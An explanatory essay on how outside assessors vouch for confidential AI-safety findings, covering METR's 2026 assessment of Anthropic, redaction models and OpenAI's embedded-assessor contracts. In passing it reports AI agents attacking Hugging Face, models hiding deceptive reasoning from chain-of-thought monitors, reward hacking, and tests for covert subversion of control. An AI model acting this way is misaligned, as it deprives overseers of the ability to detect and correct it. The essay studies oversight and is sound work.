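# How outside auditors can vouch for confidential findings they cannot publish

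## What a reader can learn from a verdict whose evidence is withheld

Companies that build advanced AI systems now show some of their most sensitive material to outside assessors, people or organizations that examine a developer's models or practices but do not work for it. The assessors publish their conclusions, but much of the evidence stays private.

Outside auditors were vouching for confidential findings long before AI. Accountants vouch for a company's books without publishing them, and nuclear inspectors report on plants whose designs stay secret. They provide assurance, which is a statement by an independent party meant to raise a reader's justified confidence in someone else's claim. The word "justified" matters because a reassuring verdict can make readers more confident without giving them a reason to be.

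The company holds the evidence and makes the claim, for example that its newest model is safe for its staff to use. The assessor sees some of the evidence, and the reader sees only what the assessor publishes. The reader may be a customer, an insurer, a member of parliament or anyone the technology could hurt.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing everything is no substitute for auditing, because many details are legitimately confidential, laypeople could not interpret them anyway, and companies that assess themselves have a poor record in other industries. (Several of the authors work for organizations that would do the auditing.) Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, puts more weight on publication. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, and thinks that companies' claims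 about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. On this view, outsiders can usefully produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the assessor is not lying, but they could check its judgment. Cotra concedes that some redaction is unavoidable. Where evidence is redacted, readers have to trust the assessor's judgment as well as its honesty.

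### What companies hold back, and why

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) illustrates the kind of material involved. METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. This text can contain a plan or a shortcut that the answer omits. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing.

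Some assessors work with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a behavior appeared. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints, according to its *Scheming research*. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also see training processes and compute allocation, meaning how a company divides its computing power between projects.

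Withheld evidence can also include records of how a company's own staff use AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence behind an Anthropic risk report: internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of model use inside the company. METR added that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

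Companies have two reasons for secrecy. The first is misuse, because an attacker could use a full account of how a tester got round a model's safeguards. The second is trade secrets, because a competitor could copy a training method or train its own model on raw reasoning text. Anthropic gave the commercial reason in November 2026, when it redacted most of what METR had found most informative about AI speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the aim as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

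Keeping details from attackers and keeping methods from rivals can both be honest reasons to withhold evidence. But details are more useful to attackers when the ability is more dangerous, and methods are more valuable to rivals when they speed up AI research more. The withheld pages are therefore likely to include those that bear most on risk, so the reader cannot treat them as a random sample of the file.

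### A small model of belief

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a company has a serious problem of a given kind. Before any assessment, the reader puts the chance at *p*. If there is a problem, the assessor finds it with probability *d*. If the assessor finds it, the public report includes that finding with probability *r*. Assume the assessor never raises a false alarm.

A clean report, meaning one that states no problem, can come about in two ways. There may be no problem, which has probability 1 − *p*. Or there is one, and the assessor either missed it or found it and did not state it, which has probability *p*(1 − *dr*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the bad route by the sum of both:

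chance of a problem after a clean report = *p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*)

Suppose the initial chance of a problem is 20% (*p* = 0.2) and the assessor is good (*d* = 0.8). If *r* is 0.9, a clean report lowers that chance to about 6.5%. If *r* is 0.25, it lowers the chance only to about 16.7%, so the reader learns very little.

The two probabilities *d* and *r* enter the formula only as a product, so skill at finding problems cannot make up for limits on reporting them. Even if the assessor detects every problem, with *r* at 0.25 the chance of a problem after a clean report is still 15.8%. Deeper access to a company raises *d* but does not by itself raise *r*.

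Dishonesty can lower *r*, but so can a redaction right (a company's contractual power to remove information from the public report), a failure to publish the report, or tact. METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it had sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment, and it linked these decisions to its need for good working relationships with the companies. By that account, METR left out only marginal claims, but *r* was still below 1 for some of what it might have said.

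A May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is evidence on the other side. In it, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the small sample and the framing of the staff survey among other faults. An assessor with *r* near zero would not publish such a verdict. It is harder to tell how far above zero *r* is, because readers cannot count any unfavorable verdicts that went unpublished.

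### When silence counts as bad news

A well-known argument in economics suggests that the reader has less to worry about, because a company's silence implies that the evidence is unfavorable. Its usual sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer takes. He may conceal any of the data but may not misreport it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, the buyer assumes that any withheld data must be very unfavorable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

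Suppose used cars come in ten equally common grades, 1 to 10, and every seller holds a certificate of the grade. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay for the average car, 5.5, so sellers of grades 6 to 10 do better by showing theirs. Buyers can then infer that a seller who shows no certificate has a car of grade 5 or below, worth 3 on average, so sellers of grades 4 and 5 show their certificates too. The average among the remaining cars falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only sellers of grade 1 cars have nothing to gain by showing their certificates. Economists call this process unraveling.

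Milgrom's result may not carry over to AI, because it requires that communication be costless and that the buyer be able to "detect any withholding", and AI assessments can fail both conditions. If it did carry over, suppressing a finding might be no better for a company than disclosing it.

Trade secrets make disclosure costly. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which surveys this literature, credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with the result that such costs keep everyone below some threshold silent. Suppose that showing a certificate cost a car seller the equivalent of two grades. Unraveling would then stop with sellers of grades 1 to 5 still silent, and buyers would value all their cars at 3, whether middling or bad. A redaction made on commercial grounds is similarly ambiguous, so it would be a mistake to read it as an admission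 of the worst.

The other failure does more damage. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price but not its future earnings, when they cannot claim to be protecting a trade secret. One explanation is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any such information. In the car example, if half the sellers at every grade have no certificate, a silent seller may be hiding a bad grade or may have nothing to show, and buyers must price the two together. Sellers with certificates for grades 1 to 4 then keep quiet too, and a silent car sells for about 4.6, even if its grade is 1.

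Jung and Kwon (1988), cited alongside Dye in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), also showed how people with bad evidence can pass for people with none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) concludes from several such models that unraveling fails when outsiders do not know how much evidence exists and its holder cannot prove a lack of it.

In METR's early 2026 pilot, any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the published report, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth began the process and left. METR disclosed this exit option and acknowledged that the pilot was not built for robust accountability.

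### What an announced redaction adds

An announcement addresses Dye's problem because the reader then knows there was something to disclose. METR does this with a redaction summary, a public statement of whether a company removed material and how much the conclusions depend on it.

Suppose, in the model, that the report carries a notice that important evidence is missing whenever the assessor finds a problem and cannot state it. Trade secrets lead to the same notice in a share *t* of the cases where the assessor found nothing wrong. If a report is clean and has no notice, any remaining problem must be one the assessor missed. With *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.8, the chance of a problem then falls to 4.8%, even if *r* is as low as 0.25.

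A clean report that does carry the notice is another matter. The chance of a problem becomes

[*pd*(1 − *r*) + *p*(1 − *d*)*t*] / [*pd*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *pd*)*t*]

and everything turns on how common innocent redactions are. With *r* at 0.25 and innocent redactions in one case out of ten, the notice is an alarm: the chance of a problem is about 61%. If half of the innocent cases carry a notice, the figure is 26%. If all of them do, it is 16.7%, exactly where the reader stood when nobody announced anything. A company that blacks out harmless pages as a matter of routine makes the notice worthless, whether or not it means to.

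METR's notices differ from one another, which is a good sign. The acceleration assessment carried a warning about the lost evidence, but the notice in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, recorded no comparable loss and stated that the text described every redaction important to the conclusions. The weakness of such a statement is that it depends on who decides which redactions are important. In the earlier pilot, METR flagged only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment, and it let companies remove some supporting detail without comment.

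### Five questions about any assessor

Readers cannot observe *d* or *r*, but they can more easily find out about the arrangements an assessor works under, which affect both. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. In the model, having too few staff lowers *d*, dependence lowers *r*, and access that the company can withdraw can lower both. METR's harsh review of May 2026 is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument, but the argument still identifies the right things to ask about. The following questions apply equally to accountants, weapons inspectors, and AI assessors.

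1. Who chooses and pays the assessor? Someone who needs the company's next invitation has a reason to be gentle. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. Money is not the only tie. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

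2. Who decides what the assessor sees? An assessor who sees only a chosen part of the evidence can be entirely honest and still wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information usually rests on bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they propose graded levels of assurance so that readers would know how far an audit relied on the company's word.

3. What may the assessor say, and does anyone announce what is missing? This covers redaction rights, vetoes, delays and silent exits. A right to disclose the fact of a redaction belongs here too, and so does the freedom to describe what kind of evidence has gone.

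4. Who checks the assessor afterwards? The checker need not be the public. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company to a House of Commons committee, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and declined to hand over the missing text. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that secrecy towards the public does not preclude showing the text to a committee in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest a standing body, an "auditor of auditors", with the power to revoke an assessor's accreditation.

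5. What does a false verdict cost the assessor? It might lose a license, a lawsuit or its good name. Cotra expects published evidence to expose weak assessors and to make it harder for companies to get away with engaging friendly ones. With secret evidence the penalty depends heavily on the answer to question 4, because an assessor loses nothing by a false verdict that nobody is in a position to discover.

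## METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much faster it was improving its models than before and how much of the change came from AI doing part of the research. When AI helps build better AI, a company's models can get ahead of its safety work before anyone outside notices. On November 5, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed and warned that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

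### What METR saw, and on what terms

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure the use of their models. METR used them mostly for data analysis.

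Anthropic also gave METR figures that it does not publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of them. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.) The list includes training metrics, the computing power spent on each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented.

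*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models. METR therefore analyzed the scores for those models but did not measure them itself. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question. Narrowing the scope limits an assessor as much as refusing a document does, though in this case readers at least learned of it.

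On October 15, nine weeks into the assessment, Anthropic announced terms for a closer arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, intended to help evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In France, Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence them.

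Three weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic had a wider power to redact the acceleration assessment, covering any non-public information. Anthropic redacted material from METR's reasons but left its verdict unchanged.

### The estimate and its ranges

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if its goal is clear and someone can grade the result. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

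The public part of the case relies on a benchmark index. Epoch AI, a research group, designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year before then, a multiple of 1.9 would mean that they rose by 19 points a year afterward.

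| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval around 1.9 reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not uncertainty about METR's choice of models or its assumption about how difficulty is spread among the tasks. Changing that assumption gave results ranging from 1.1, which is hardly a change, to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models fit the benchmarks less closely than other developers' models do.

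The rate of progress may also not have changed. A single jump in ability raises every later score, so a line drawn through the jump looks steeper even if progress then continues at the old pace. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could argue that such a jump happened with Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. In Brinsa's more cautious account of METR's view, the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible, but an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the increase.

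Much of this detail was lost when others reported the finding. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and did not mention well-specified tasks in that sentence. METR considers the link between benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain, and notes that models are close to the top scores on a growing number of Anthropic's benchmarks.

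METR was less sure about the cause of the acceleration than about the speed of progress. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

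METR could not settle the question from the interviews. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, had already questioned a smaller claim of the same kind. It gave a low-confidence estimate that AI made the staff's labor only about 1.55 times as fast. Even when staff can set up experiments faster, the experiments may still have to wait for computers, and they may fail.

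### What Anthropic removed

In the redaction summary at the top of its report, METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The redactions were in the evidence behind those conclusions, and Anthropic justified them by saying that the information could help competitors. METR's terms with Anthropic gave it the right to tell readers this.

Later in the report, METR included a table of important evidence, sorted by whether METR could discuss it. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability from the same computing power through better methods. Estimates of it are a more direct measure of what AI researchers would speed up than benchmark scores are, so they would help a reader judge METR's guess of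 80%. The details of bottlenecks bear on whether the acceleration can continue.

METR said that the table and the notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions, but that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A reader can therefore learn that a piece of evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, but not which conclusion it supports.

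Publishing the missing evidence would not have made the answer obvious. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Its absence still matters, because a second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous and two honest experts can look at the same charts and disagree. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

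Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. He conceded that they would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up their own work. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa observes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

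### What a reader can still check

Anyone can repeat part of the benchmark analysis, because scores for released models are public. But those scores do not rule out the single-jump explanation. The scores that count against it come from models that outsiders cannot test, so readers have to trust Anthropic's measurements of those models as well as METR's analysis.

Some of the benchmark results for unreleased models may become checkable later. If Anthropic releases one of the models, outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves and compare, but they can't do this for a model that Anthropic never releases. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them, which puts them on the same timeline as the released ones.

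Readers cannot check the share due to AI in the same way, because METR published no breakdown by stage of training and weighed the competing explanations partly with evidence that Anthropic removed. METR's finding on bottlenecks is even harder to check. Mowshowitz lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Without that analysis, readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked for such obstacles.

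Considering who benefits from the result helps a little in assessing it. METR's finding was awkward for Anthropic, which had told the public in August that its speed-up was below a factor of two. But rapid improvement attracts investors and customers, so the finding was not clearly against Anthropic's interest.

### Two versions of the August Risk Report

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports arguing that its models do not pose unacceptable dangers. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research by AI, which Redwood Research's essay gives as a factor of two. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this as the company's belief that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

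METR also had the private version, and Brinsa describes how it differed. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used numbers from the private version to derive a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

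The public sentence reported the central estimate accurately but omitted the admission that the true figure might be above two. Readers most needed that admission because the threshold is two. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had found the 186-page document moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He could not test that presumption, but METR could compare the two versions.

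In its formal review of this part of the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also thought those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra, the METR researcher who argues for publishing evidence about risk, said that the models appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

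METR's central figures do not quite establish that AI has doubled the rate of progress. If progress is twice as fast and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI multiplies the rate by about 1.7. If progress is three times as fast and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, it multiplies the rate by about 2.1. A twofold threshold that counts only AI's contribution could therefore be met or missed within the range that METR considered unsurprising. If the threshold counts the overall rate of progress, "about twice" is already at the threshold.

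On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy allows for this if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said it expected the speed-up, basing this on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This let Anthropic accept the consequences of the threshold without agreeing that its July models had crossed it, so METR's criticism of the August report remains unanswered. Readers can hold the company to the filing because investors can sue over false statements in it, but the filing doesn't show whether METR's review changed anyone's mind.

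### How the reviews changed in a year

METR's first review of this kind, in October 2025, was more modest. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic wrote the argument, published most of the evidence for it, and asked METR to criticize it.

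Anthropic also asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material to any disagreement. METR found the redactions small, reasonable and marked where they occurred in the text. Readers could not see the missing passages, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether those passages should be secret.

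METR was also allowed to question Anthropic. It gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalized the model for writing down reasoning about deception. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought while still having them. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication within the company.

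METR's verification of the other answers was limited. It wanted to look for contradictions by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's responses, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model, and it could not publish the completed checklist. When it announced the review, METR said that it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

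In March 2026 METR assessed the sabotage case for a newer Anthropic model. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version of the report dated March 3. METR (2026) also published its review of a February version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. The same month, it reported a test that depended less on Anthropic's word. According to METR's list of publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

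METR's critical review of May 2026, on automated research, showed a gap in the procedure. METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, because the company had summarized its internal evidence instead of publishing it with parts blacked out. A review of redactions cannot detect evidence that was left out of a summary. METR also criticized the staff survey, because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It made a similar criticism of the Slack polls in November.

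The terms of METR's work still varied between projects in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The review appeared five days after the announcement that METR's embedded team would face no veto, but METR had started it under older terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

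Over the year, METR went from reading Anthropic's argument to building its own from private data. In the earlier model's terms, *d*, the chance of finding a problem, almost certainly rose. It is less clear how *r*, the chance of a finding reaching the public, changed. The power to veto had no visible effect on the October review, though it sounds more alarming than the power to redact, which removed most of the best evidence in November.

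### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges had made the case against METR in September, before the November results. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had promised to embed evaluators such as METR and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges replied that an accountant with ties like METR's to the people it audits would probably have to withdraw. An accountant who had lived with or dated them would normally count as conflicted, and METR shares a research center with staff from AI companies. Gyges praised METR's candor about such ties but thought the plan so inadequate that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

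Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in assessing frontier models and independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's fees. But METR acknowledges that AI companies provide it with access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It could not have done the November assessment without access to Anthropic's data and staff. Any embedded team would probably fail a strict test of operational independence.

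METR also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The disclosure is to METR's credit, and it also supports Gyges's point. Few people can assess frontier AI, the companies want to hire them, and a rule against owning shares doesn't address the conflicts of interest this creates.

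The November assessment is fair evidence against the charge of evasion, because a company seeking a compliant evaluator would not have wanted one that compared its private and public reports and published the difference. But Gyges was largely right about authority. Anthropic could decline requests, it cancelled the check on computing power, and it decided what readers would see. Anthropic's comparison of METR to a bank examiner fits METR's work on site better than its powers or audience. A bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers, so the bank cannot refuse a request for its records, and the agency can order it to change its conduct. Examiners also report to that agency in confidence, while METR reports to the public.

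METR faces uneven penalties as well. It noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. A harsh report could therefore soon reduce that access, while a lenient one would harm only METR's reputation, and only if somebody later found the mistake. For now, nobody outside METR and Anthropic is known to have read the redacted text, which Anthropic has declined to give to a House of Commons committee. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members of Congress to see the full report. Readers whom neither METR nor Anthropic had chosen could then check METR's judgment.

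## OpenAI's contracts with embedded assessors

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let embedded assessors publish their findings. These assessors are outsiders who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give them "employee-like access". The pledge came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

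Until then, outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also be most dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. Apollo therefore wanted assessors to have "employee-equivalent access". The next day, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' promises but warned that the work might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

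Two unnamed people told Reuters that by mid-October both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that an assessor could carry trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person said that trade secrets can overlap with evidence about a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

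The September promises did not rule out a company leaving an assessor's verdict alone but removing the evidence for it, as Anthropic did with METR. OpenAI had also set conditions early. On September 22 it published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these included time to fix findings before publication.

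### The four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two were with Apollo Research and METR. The others were with Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specializes in studying what happens inside a model as it computes (interpretability). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought all four were good choices, but noted that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

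| Assessor | What it examines | Length or stages | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only preliminarily | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
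| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A public report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing the insides of models | A continuing collaboration | Some findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire does a different kind of work from the other assessors, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve their models, which may make those models safer, but the public doesn't see most of the findings and so gains little assurance from them.

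OpenAI limits what assessors can examine, and their freedom within those limits varies. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but the first phase covers only one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Transluce will review a selection of the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading). It will also see raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the assessor can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will be able to examine OpenAI's decisions.

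Transluce's staff will use devices, computing power and a temporary workspace provided by OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company that gave outsiders access to its unreleased models would want some check like this. But OpenAI has already chosen the organization, and it could also use its right to approve individuals to keep out a persistent critic.

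If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so someone besides Transluce and OpenAI's managers will be able to compare the public report with the evidence. No such reader is known for METR's assessment of Anthropic. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, so a skeptical reader has to trust both it and Transluce.

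OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before taking a job that would create a conflict. The companies worried in October that an assessor who left for a rival could take OpenAI's secrets along. The danger that matters to readers is that an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to write a gentle report, and a rule designed to protect secrets may do nothing about that. Conflicts can also involve a whole organization. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

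OpenAI receives Transluce's report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce has editorial control over the rest and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors use the same standard, readers will be able to compare engagements.

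A second, more severe restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one of them. In the earlier model, *r* is zero for any problem that appears only in these internal models, so a clean public report cannot reduce a reader's estimate of that risk. Apollo thought embedded assessors were most necessary for these unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee will see the results, which may help OpenAI govern itself but does not help the public.

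OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication for what it calls "responsible disclosure periods". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. Waiting makes sense when a finding would show attackers a way past a safeguard, but less so when the finding is that training taught a model to deceive, because attackers can do little with that and OpenAI may have no quick fix. Meanwhile, people inside and outside the company may keep using the model without knowing about the deception. A delay can therefore do the same harm as a redaction if readers need the finding before the delay ends.

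### Redaction and attestation in Apollo's terms

Apollo set out to test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion here means a model's covert attempts to defeat the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the remaining claims. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

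Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls meta-transparency. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may keep evidence secret, but it may not stop Apollo from saying that evidence is missing or what difference that makes.

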